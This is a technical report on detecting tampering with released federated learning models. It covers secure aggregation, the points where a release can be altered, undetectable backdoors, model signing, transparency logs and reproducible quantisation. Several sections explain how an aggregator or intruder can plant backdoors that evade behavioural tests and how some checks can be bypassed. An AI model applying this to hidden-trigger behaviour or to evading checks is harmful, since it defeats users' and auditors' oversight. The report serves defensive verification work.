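# Detecting unauthorised changes to deployed federated learning models

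## How a federated model is trained, released and exposed to change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. These parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or millions of phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a coordinating server, the aggregator. The aggregator combines these results into one shared model, the global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method under that name, with language models and image classifiers for phones as its main examples. By 2024, Google, Apple and Meta all had production systems of this kind, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024).

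Federated learning keeps the data with the clients but does much less to protect the model. The aggregator computes the model, and other people then package, distribute and run it, mostly out of the clients' sight. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that clients still have to trust the server to some extent. Eight years later, Daly and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem that users and outside auditors could verify very little of what the server computes. Anyone who depends on a release (one version of the global model distributed for use) therefore has reason to check whether it is the model that the agreed process should have produced. An attacker may have altered it, or a faulty file conversion may have changed it by accident. Checking requires comparing the model with a reference: an exact expected file, the record of earlier rounds, or a specification of how the model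 should behave. Which of these an observer can obtain depends on how the model was made and on the observer's position in the system.

### One training round

A model trained on phones typically goes through 500 to 10,000 rounds of training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the aggregator selects some clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The aggregator then sends them a training program and the current weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Each selected client runs the program on its own data, which changes the weights slightly, and uploads the result. The aggregator combines the uploads, sometimes leaving out clients that respond too slowly, and then updates the global model.

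In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, combining means taking a weighted average, in which a client with more training examples counts for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the weights client $k$ reached by local training, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the selected clients.

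Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0.50, and three clients. Client A has 100 examples and trains the weight to 0.60, client B has 300 and reaches 0.40, and client C has 600 and reaches 0.70. Weighting each result by the client's share of the examples gives a new global weight of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. Clients often upload only the differences from the old weight (+0.10, −0.10 and +0.20), which can save bandwidth (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The weighted average of the differences is +0.10, and adding it to the old weight again gives 0.60.

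Now suppose the aggregator sends back 0.65. Client B knows only that it uploaded 0.40 and received 0.65. Honest updates from the other two clients could have produced the same figure (for instance, 0.62 from A and 0.78 from C), so B cannot tell whether the average is correct.

### Secure aggregation

The update a device uploads can reveal private data. In a keyboard model, for example, some weights change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the update reveals which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and proposes a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing more about any single one.

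The protocol rests on random numbers that cancel. In the example above, let each client multiply its weight by its number of examples, which gives 60, 120 and 420. The aggregator needs only their sum, 600, which it divides by the 1,000 examples. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, the mask; one of the two adds it and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, the way a clock wraps around at twelve. Say A and B share the mask 3,500, A and C share 8,200, and B and C share 2,750:

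- A sends 60 + 3,500 + 8,200, which wraps to 1,760.
- B sends 120 − 3,500 + 2,750, which wraps to 9,370.
- C sends 420 − 8,200 − 2,750, which wraps to 9,470.

Each number looks random on its own, but their sum is 20,600, which wraps to 600. The aggregator obtains the total number of examples, 1,000, in the same way.

If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have clients exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets, so that the remaining clients can help remove the leftover masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how later versions reduced the overhead by having each client share masks with a few neighbours instead of with everyone.

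Secure aggregation makes the average harder to check afterwards, because the aggregator never held the individual updates in readable form and so cannot give them to an auditor to redo the sum. Rizzini and colleagues note that the record of such a round may contain only commitments, which are sealed values that fix an update without disclosing it. Masking also does not limit what the aggregator does with the sum, so in the example the aggregator can still announce 0.65.

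### Institutions and phones, copies and services

Most federated learning takes place in one of two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them according to Avent and colleagues. The aggregator can address each client by name, and each may take part in every round and carry information from one round to the next. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices. There can be up to ten billion of them in principle, and 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. A phone will probably take part in a training task only once. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) places the most prominent production systems in the cross-device setting.

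A hospital that has taken part in 200 rounds can detect a changed model much more easily than a phone can. It can store every global model it received and notice when the next one departs from the pattern. It also has contracts with the other hospitals and staff who can call them. A phone has received perhaps one intermediate model, so it has no history to compare a new one with.

A finished model is either copied to each client or kept on a server, where people query it through an interface. Google's Gboard keyboard runs its language models on the phone. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), this gives faster responses and better privacy in use. Someone who controls the device can, at least in principle, read the weights from such a copy, which security researchers call white-box access. A user of a served model has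 black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. An ordinary phone app that can call an on-device model but not open it also has black-box access.

### From the last round to the user

The models broadcast to phones during training are temporary and never make live predictions. Users get a model only through a separate launch process, which Avent and colleagues describe as manual quality assurance, a live comparison in which some devices run the new model and others the old one, and then a staged rollout. The application's owner sets this procedure, usually without regard to how the model was trained, so people and software that had no part in the federated process handle the release. The final average is also the only global model that is not sent back to phones for another round, so only the aggregator's side has seen it before the launch.

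*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a live comparison on part of the production population of Gboard, Google's keyboard. The new English language model had trained for three weeks and its predecessor for two months. Typing speed and how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions both stayed level. Such measures would quickly expose a broken model but are poorly suited to finding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Under the definition in *FAROS* (2026), a backdoor is successful if the trigger forces the output that the attacker chose and the model performs indistinguishably from an honest one on ordinary inputs.

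Two standard tools give files stronger protection than behaviour has. A cryptographic digest, or hash, is a short string of fixed length computed from a file. The same file always yields the same digest, changing a single bit yields a completely different one, and a sound digest function makes it infeasible to construct a second file that matches. A digital signature also links the file to its publisher, who computes the signature from the digest with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Both tools establish that a file has stayed the same since someone computed the digest or signed it, but if the model was already wrong then, the digest and signature will still match.

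### Where a release can change, and who can see it

A release can change at six points on its way to the user. The table shows what each party can observe at each point if nobody has added special checks. The outside auditor might be a regulator or a hired expert.

| Point of change | Clients | Operator of the aggregator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| During aggregation | Their own update and the model that comes back | Everything, except single updates under secure aggregation | Only what the operator discloses |
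| After aggregation, before release | The release, without the true average to set beside it | Both versions | The release, and records of the rounds if the operator kept any |
| Storage and packaging | The packaged file | The file it handed over, and the package if it also builds that | Both files, if their holders supply them |
| Delivery | Their own copy | What it sent, which may differ from what arrived | Copies that clients choose to share |
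| Device memory | The stored file; the loaded weights only with special software | Nothing, unless the machine is its own | Nothing without access to the machine |
| Serving | Answers to their own queries | Everything if it runs the service, otherwise answers | Answers, unless the operator opens the machine |

During aggregation, whoever controls the aggregator can leave out a client, give it the wrong weight or add a term of their own. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists direct manipulation of the global model's parameters among the server's powers, next to attacks on the aggregation mechanism itself. An intruder with administrator rights has the same powers, and a programming error can have the same effect. Clients can also upload poisoned updates, in which case the aggregator may compute the average exactly as agreed and still produce a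 model with a backdoor.

Even if the average is correct, the weights may change after aggregation and before anyone signs them. Changing them at this stage takes no more access than tampering with the sum, and it suits an attacker better because later honest updates would tend to erase anything planted earlier. For this reason, the malicious server in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) retrains the final model just before release. Secure aggregation does not prevent the alteration itself, since the aggregator by then holds the global model in plaintext.

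**Storage and packaging.** The model sits in a file store between the aggregator and the user, and a build system often converts it, for example by rounding the weights to fewer bits so that they fit on a phone. Storage administrators, engineers with access to the build system and anyone who has stolen their passwords can replace the file. Accidents are also likely here, such as someone packaging last month's version or a conversion tool mishandling one layer. Even legitimate conversion changes the model's digest, so a client with the digest of the original weights cannot use it to check the converted package.

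**Delivery.** A party that controls the network or the download server can swap the file in transit unless the client checks a signature. The aggregator can also send different models to different clients, and each may carry a valid signature. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a server can get around secure aggregation by doing this during training. In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025) study a server that runs two aggregations and sends one result only to its targets, assuming that clients cannot communicate with each other. Clients that can compare digests can easily expose the deception. *Flamingo* (2023) makes this comparison automatic. Every client mixes the digest of the model it received into the seeds of its masks, so the masks cancel only if all clients hold the same model. After launch, however, a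 difference between the models on two phones is by itself weak evidence of tampering, because staged rollouts deliberately put two versions into use at once.

**Device memory.** To run a model, a device copies the weights from the stored file into working memory, where they can be changed while the file stays intact. Malicious software with sufficient access rights can overwrite them. Rowhammer, a technique that reads or writes certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip, can change them without permission to write to that memory. Earlier work designed backdoors that need only one flipped bit in the model. *ROBBIN* (2026) objects that these designs assume an attacker can flip any bit, whereas the bits that can be flipped differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor built for one device may fail on another. This makes the attack hard to spread across a million phones,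 but it offers less protection where one server answers everyone's queries.

When users query a model through a service, the operator can replace the model at any time, for all users or only some. The operator can also keep the weights and change the surrounding software, such as the code that prepares inputs or filters outputs. A cloud provider or an intruder on the serving machine may be able to do the same. Users don't have the model file, so they can't compute its digest and can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones.

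## What makes a change unauthorised

A federated model changes constantly by design, through training rounds, file conversions and further training on clients' own copies, so detecting unauthorised changes requires a definition that separates them from legitimate ones. A release is authorised if the agreed procedure produced it from the agreed inputs and it has since undergone only recorded conversions. Any other difference in the deployed model is an unauthorised change, regardless of who made it or whether it does harm.

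To apply this definition, the parties must write down the procedure and keep a log. Rizzini and colleagues describe a specification that the parties declare before training. It can set the model's architecture and starting weights, how clients train, which updates the server may accept, how it combines them, and any privacy mechanism. The log is append-only, so old entries cannot be altered. It starts with the specification and the initial model, then lists for each round the updates submitted, the updates admitted, the aggregate and the resulting model. Their scheme covers only training and aggregation, so packaging needs further entries that record, for every conversion, the tool, its version and settings, and the digests of the file before and after.

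The agreed inputs are the previous global model, the clients' updates and any random numbers the procedure uses. Some systems add random noise to the aggregate so that nobody can infer one person's data from it. In the earlier example, the correct average was 0.60 and the server announced 0.65. If the procedure includes noise, the server can attribute the extra 0.05 to it. Nobody can refute this unless the specification also defines how to draw the noise and lets others check the draw.

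*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing such rules as code. A program checks the required evidence, such as signatures from named people, and issues a permit. The environment that holds the model or data then carries out an operation only for someone who presents the permit. Parts of this exist already. Fed-BioMed, a framework for medical research, requires each participating site to approve a training workflow before it runs there. The enterprise version of Flower, another framework, can restrict sites to applications that a trusted party has vetted and signed. These controls govern what runs at the clients, so they don't verify what the aggregator released.

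### Poisoning, drift and personalisation

If a client's poisoned update passes the agreed rules and the server averages it correctly, the release is harmful but authorised. An investigator who compares it with the log will find no discrepancy, because the weakness lies in the rules for accepting updates. The release is unauthorised if the server broke those rules. For example, if the specification requires the server to reject any update that moves the weight by more than 0.15, the server should have excluded Client C's update of +0.20. The average of the other two clients is 0.45, so a release of 0.60 would be unauthorised.

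Ordinary drift between rounds is simpler, because a release is compared with the model this round should have produced, and the previous model is only an input to that round. In the example, a move from 0.50 to 0.60 is therefore legitimate, while a release that stayed at 0.50 would be unauthorised even though it would match the last legitimate model exactly.

In personalisation, a client continues training its copy of the model on its own data, as when a keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary. The resulting model differs from every other copy in use. It is authorised if the agreed procedure allows local training and the client stayed within the procedure's limits, but no outsider can recompute it without the client's private data. A client can make checking easier by storing the global weights and its own adjustments in separate files, because the global file then still has the same digest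 as everyone else's.

### Four hard cases

A compressed copy of a model has different bytes from the original and gives nearly the same outputs. If the log contains the conversion and repeating it yields the same file, the copy is authorised. Similar outputs alone are not enough, because an attacker could add a backdoor while compressing the model and leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. An engineer's unlogged compression is also unauthorised, even if it is harmless, because otherwise someone would have to decide after the fact how similar the outputs must be. Some conversion tools do not produce identical bytes on every run. The parties need to agree a tolerance for these tools beforehand, and an attacker can hide a small change within it.

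Suppose the server silently drops client B from the example round. It averages A and C correctly and gets 480 / 700, or about 0.69, instead of 0.60. The release is unauthorised even though the arithmetic is right, because the server left out a valid update. Rizzini and colleagues treat whether the server admitted the right updates and whether it combined the admitted updates correctly as separate claims. Of the 13 verification systems they reviewed, ten address correct combination and only two address correct admission. A server can also drop a client legitimately. Connections fail, and a specification may tell the server to proceed once enough updates have arrived. The log should then show which clients were missing and which rule applied.

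The weights can also stay the same while the software around them changes. An image model trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 will give useless answers if new preprocessing code supplies values between 0 and 255. An operator can change a language model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) includes system prompts and configuration data in what an inspector with full access must see. A release must therefore be defined as the weights and everything else that the specification fixes about how inputs become outputs. Editing the system prompt is an unauthorised change if the specification fixes the prompt, but is permitted if the specification leaves the prompt to each application's owner.

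Finally, someone may ship the wrong checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by mistake. For example, the agreed process produced the file, its digest appears in the log and its signature is valid, but the log entry is for round 180 and the announced release is from round 200. The change is unauthorised whether the cause was carelessness or an attack, although the cause matters for the response. To detect the change, a client has to know which round the release should come from.

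### Writing down permitted changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This requirement is a poor fit for software that improves through retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA (2025) issued the current version under the same title in August 2025.

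A plan contains a list of specific modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each one, and an assessment of benefits and risks. If the plan lists a later change and the manufacturer makes it exactly as the protocol prescribes, the manufacturer documents the change and needs no new application. Otherwise, the ordinary rules for device changes apply. The 2025 version keeps these two conditions, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Under the 2024 text, a departure from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

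Ten hospitals might train a tumour detector together under a plan that permits retraining every quarter, provided that at least eight of them take part and the new model detects at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If they retrain with only seven hospitals, the plan does not cover the change, even though retraining is permitted and the new model detects 94% of the tumours.

The FDA's categories also fit several of the cases above. Manufacturers can plan changes to inputs, including how software normalises data. They should state how often updates will occur, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same change. If a change adapts the software to one clinic or patient, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify it.

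Few manufacturers use the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. The researchers looked for four elements, the three parts and a way of notifying users, and found all four reported in 72% of the plans. A plan is also a limited safeguard against tampering, because its acceptance criteria measure performance, which a well-made backdoor leaves intact.

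### Three kinds of reference

A specification determines what a release should be, but to check a particular release an observer still needs one of the three references.

The strongest reference is the exact expected file, because comparing against it gives a yes or no answer and practically never raises a false alarm. For some ordinary software, an outsider can create this file independently by compiling the published source code. For a federated model, the outsider would have to repeat the training, which requires the clients' private data, or at least repeat the averaging, which requires updates that secure aggregation hides even from the server. The model also changes every round, so each expected file is valid for only one round, and only the aggregator computes the next one. If the aggregator publishes a digest of the result, clients must trust that the result was correct unless a proof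 of correct aggregation accompanies it.

If the exact file is missing, the record of earlier rounds may help. Suppose each of the last twenty rounds moved the example weight by between 0.02 and 0.12. A jump from 0.50 to 0.65 would stand out, but the observer would not notice if the server released 0.61 instead of 0.60. An honest round can also stand out, for example because a new hospital with different patients has joined. The observer therefore has to accept some false alarms or some missed changes.

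The third kind of reference is a specification of behaviour, such as a list of inputs with acceptable answers or a minimum accuracy. It requires no access to the weights, so even the user of a served model can apply it. It covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so it can miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need more than 300,000 years to try them all.

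### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, a tester can't do better than blind search, for instance by looking for traces in the weights. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans, and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to adjust a few insignificant digits of an application so that the model approves the loan.

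The result rests on four premises:

1. The attacker produces the model, so the tester never sees an honest version being made.
2. The tester's computing time is limited. Technically, it may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying all possible keys.
3. Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve within that limit. Much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind.
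4. The tester has a specified kind of access, either to the model's answers alone or to its complete description.

If they hold, every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $h$ is an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ is a backdoored one, and the test outputs 1 to raise an alarm. The security parameter is $n$, which the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. The bound on the right shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. The first probability is the test's false alarm rate, the share of honestly trained models that it flags. A test that flags 3% of honestly trained models will also flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so it is useless for detecting backdoors.

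Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can use only the model's inputs and outputs. This version applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even a tester who can query the original model cannot feasibly find an input on which it and the backdoored model disagree. However, someone who opens the backdoored model's file may be able to see the backdoor.

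In the white-box version, the tester receives all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. This version covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights in which training adjusts only the output layer. It also relies on more specific assumptions, namely that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding faint patterns in random data are hard. The attacker can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Typical federated models train all their layers over hundreds of rounds, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box backdoor would survive that. A black-box backdoor can survive, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make any network immune to further training without changing its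 answers. Such a network would be conspicuous during federated training because every client's update would be zero, but an attacker who alters only the final release avoids that problem.

The result does not apply to someone who has a trusted copy of the same release, saved before the alteration. They can check whether the two files have the same digest, without judging whether the model looks honest. They must compare the files, because the black-box guarantee holds even against someone who compares the answers of both models. A trusted copy therefore does not help a user who can only query the served model to detect this kind of backdoor. Last round's model cannot serve as a trusted copy of this round's, since an honest new model would also differ from it. A dishonest aggregator is thus in the same position as the company in the loan example, because it makes the model and nobody else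 has the honest version.

Later work has extended the result and found limits to it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the lattice-based white-box backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find equally effective input changes without the key. They prove a stronger result for certain deep networks, in which a fixed random first layer compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by much. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that receive almost the same output, which can produce false matches. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. If the first layer reduces $n$ input values to $m$, the tester's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic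 factors. For a million values reduced to 100, this is 0.01, so a test could flag backdoored models at most about one percentage point more often than clean ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to standard image classifiers, but the backdoor lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a tester who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses.

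Kaneko proved that if an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the full model and as many labelled examples can recover the rule that distinguishes triggers from ordinary inputs. Any training procedure that installs the backdoor from those examples has in effect learned this rule, so the defender can run the same procedure. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn simple secret rules, but both stayed at chance level when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The proof covers poisoned data but not altered weights, as when a client uploads specially constructed weights or an aggregator edits the global ones. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which in practice usually come from deliberate attack exercises or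 incident investigations.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing time is also limited, defence is easier than learning the model's task from scratch. But under these conditions defence is still impossible for classes of models rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, whose workings nobody can feasibly extract from their code.

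A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's adjustments. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove backdoors using only queries, depending on the properties of the correct labels. Such methods can protect users, but the defender still won't know whether anyone altered the model.

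Rizzini and colleagues conclude from the 2022 result that inspecting the finished model cannot replace evidence of how the parties made it. Because of the white-box version of that result, this evidence must also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues name three ways to do this. The verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

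## Checking the model file and the software around it

A client that knows the digest of the expected file can check its copy in seconds, without judging how the model behaves. The hard parts are getting that digest through a channel the attacker does not control and making sure that the file the client checked is the one that runs.

### Computing the digest

The client passes the whole file through a digest function, usually one called SHA-256, and compares the result with the published value. The time this takes depends on the size of the file and on the slower of two rates, the rate at which storage delivers data and the rate at which the processor hashes it:

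$$t \approx \frac{\text{size}}{\min(r_{\text{read}},\, r_{\text{hash}})}$$

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report up to 26 seconds for hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter the file is about 6.4 GB, so the processor handled roughly 250 MB per second. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured larger files on a cloud server whose disk delivered about 130 MB per second:

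| Model file | Download alone | Hashing during download | Hashing after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190 s | 190 s | 204 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220 s | 2,220 s | 3,407 s |

Hashing the 14 GB file afterwards added 13 seconds, or about 1 GB per second, because much of the file was still in memory. The 140 GB file did not fit in memory, so the server had to reread it from disk, which added 20 minutes. Hashing each piece as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the time in both cases, since the processor would otherwise have been waiting for data. By these figures, a 5 GB model takes 5 to 20 seconds to hash from memory and about 40 seconds from a slow disk. A 20 MB keyboard model takes less than a tenth of a second.

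Gan and Ghodsi speed up the computation with a Merkle tree. They split the model into blocks, hash all blocks in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), then hash the results in pairs until one digest remains. This was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. Their software can also produce a digest for each layer. If hospitals agree to train only the last two layers of a model, comparing layer digests will show whether the server changed the other layers, but not whether the two trained layers are correct.

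### Signing every file in a release

If the digest sits next to the model on the download server, an intruder can replace both. A signature prevents this as long as the intruder lacks the publisher's secret key. The signature should cover the weights, the configuration files and, for language models, the tokenizer that splits text into units.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its digest, and one signature that covers the whole manifest. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. A client recomputes each digest, compares it with the manifest and then verifies the signature. In the earlier example of an image model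 that suddenly receives pixel values between 0 and 255, this check would detect the change to the preprocessing code if the manifest included that code, even though the weights were unchanged.

Many publishers sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's input. Developers often edit templates after signing the weights, so the signature doesn't cover them. The attack fails if the publisher signs the entire bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model.

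Publishers must also keep their signing keys safe. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system proves its identity through an ordinary login service. It then receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so anyone can verify the signature after the certificate expires.

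The tools are available, but few systems use them from end to end. Version 1.0 of the signing library came out in April 2025, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled "alpha". OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has adopted the format and that Google's Kaggle has tested automatic signing during upload. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up signature enforcement for downloaded models by hand.

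A signature shows who released a file, but not whether the file is correct. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signatures can't reveal earlier alterations. Similarly, the server in the running example can sign its false weight of 0.65. That signature still has some value as evidence, because the server can't later deny having issued the weight.

An old release also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker who controls the file store can deliberately cause the earlier mix-up of rounds 180 and 200. The attacker might do this because the older version has a known weakness. Kliukovkin proposes that the client check the signed model name and version as well as the signer, but how the client can determine which version is current remains an open problem.

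### Verifying at load time

The best time to verify a release is when the software loads it, because someone with access to the storage may have changed the file since the last check. Kliukovkin studied this step in KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of servers. The cluster's security rules can approve a model by name before the program starts, but a name like "latest" may point to a different file by the time the download begins. Only the component that receives the data can rule this out, so Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's downloader compute the digest, verify the signature and pass on the model only if both are correct.

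The downloader must also refuse to start the model if the signature is missing or the verification program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. This rule lets the same attacker stop the service by damaging a file, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The proposal also includes a warning-only mode for a limited period while operators prepare their existing models, but this mode offers no protection.

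Even a strict check leaves a gap between verification and use. In KServe, the verified file sits on a volume that other programs in the same group may be able to modify. If only the model server restarts, it reads the file again without checking it. Gan and Ghodsi narrow the gap by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel Labs, takes the same approach. However, hardware proof that nobody tampered with the check itself will require a new generation of Intel's secure hardware.

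### A public log and a server that sends two versions

A dishonest aggregator can send different models to different clients, each with a valid signature. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated platform for hospitals in which sending a message only to selected sites is a normal feature.

Suppose ten hospitals have finished round 200. The server sends the correct weight, 0.60, to nine of them and 0.65 to hospital B, and it signs both files. The digests, shortened to four characters, are `a41f` for the first file and `7c09` for the second. Every hospital finds a valid signature. If the hospitals compare digests over the phone, they find that B's is different, so they know that the server sent two versions, but not yet which one is correct.

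Millions of phones can't compare digests this way, but they can use a public append-only log. Each client accepts a release only if its digest appears in the log under the announced round. If the server logs only `a41f`, B's software rejects the file. If it logs both digests, anyone who reads the log will see two entries for round 200.

A phone can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the digest at the top, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from the entry to the root, and the phone uses them to recompute the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof has 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

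The log's operator could also cheat by showing B a separate log that contains `7c09`. The two logs would have different roots, so clients need to compare roots with each other or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root they see. This is far less work than comparing every model, because one root covers all releases.

A log also helps during staged rollouts, because if the publisher logs both versions, each phone can check that it has one of them. Sigstore adds that a company can watch the log for releases signed in its name that it never approved. But if the server sends 0.65 to all ten hospitals and logs its digest, all these checks will pass.

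The model can also be altered on its way from server to client. In FL-Net, a central relay passes on all messages. Hospitals encrypt their updates so that only the recipient can read them, but the aggregator's broadcasts of the global model are protected only by the ordinary encryption on each connection to the relay. Someone who took over the relay could therefore alter a broadcast for every hospital at once. The hospitals' digests would then match, so the hospitals would also have to compare them with the digest that the aggregator computed before sending.

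### When a legitimate conversion changes the digest

Most people who run a language model on their own computer use a compressed copy with weights rounded to about four bits. The company that compressed the model can sign the copy, but users then have to trust that company. To verify the copy independently, someone must repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this is possible. They took the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a common format, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and excluded two that had no model file. The original weights (or at least those of the parent model) and any calibration data were available for 148 of the remaining 198. None of the 198 recorded the computing environment of the conversion, and only 19 stated the version of the conversion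 tool.

The environment matters because it affects how computers round numbers. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it performs both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Only some compilers merge the two operations. During compression, the tool tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the tool keeps, and therefore the values it stores.

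Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. They succeeded with one using only the information the publisher had provided. They then added two missing details: whether the compiler merges operations and how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors, the usual type in PCs, and five on ARM processors.

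Publishers could avoid much of the problem by using a compiler setting that forbids merging. With this setting, two platforms produced identical files in all four compression formats that Liu and Tsai compared, and there was no detectable effect on quality in the one model they evaluated. Publishers also need to supply the calibration file, which records how important each weight is. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file from the same text, typical values differed by only about 0.005%, but 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays differed after compression.

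Liu and Tsai also measured how much an attacker could hide if the parties accept small differences instead. The differences between honest conversions could mask random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or three million weights in a model with 1.5 billion. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

A verifier who can't afford to repeat the whole conversion can recompute randomly chosen blocks. If an attacker has altered $m$ of $N$ blocks, the chance of finding at least one of them in $k$ random draws is about

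$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}$$

If 100 of a million blocks have been altered, the verifier has to check about 30,000 blocks for a 95% chance of detection. If only one has been altered, it has to check 950,000 different blocks, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

In a federated system, clients often receive only the converted package, not the final weights it was made from. The aggregator therefore has to give at least one auditor those weights, along with the conversion tool, its settings and the calibration file. Even then, a faithful conversion will carry over any backdoor already in the weights.

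### Files that run code when opened

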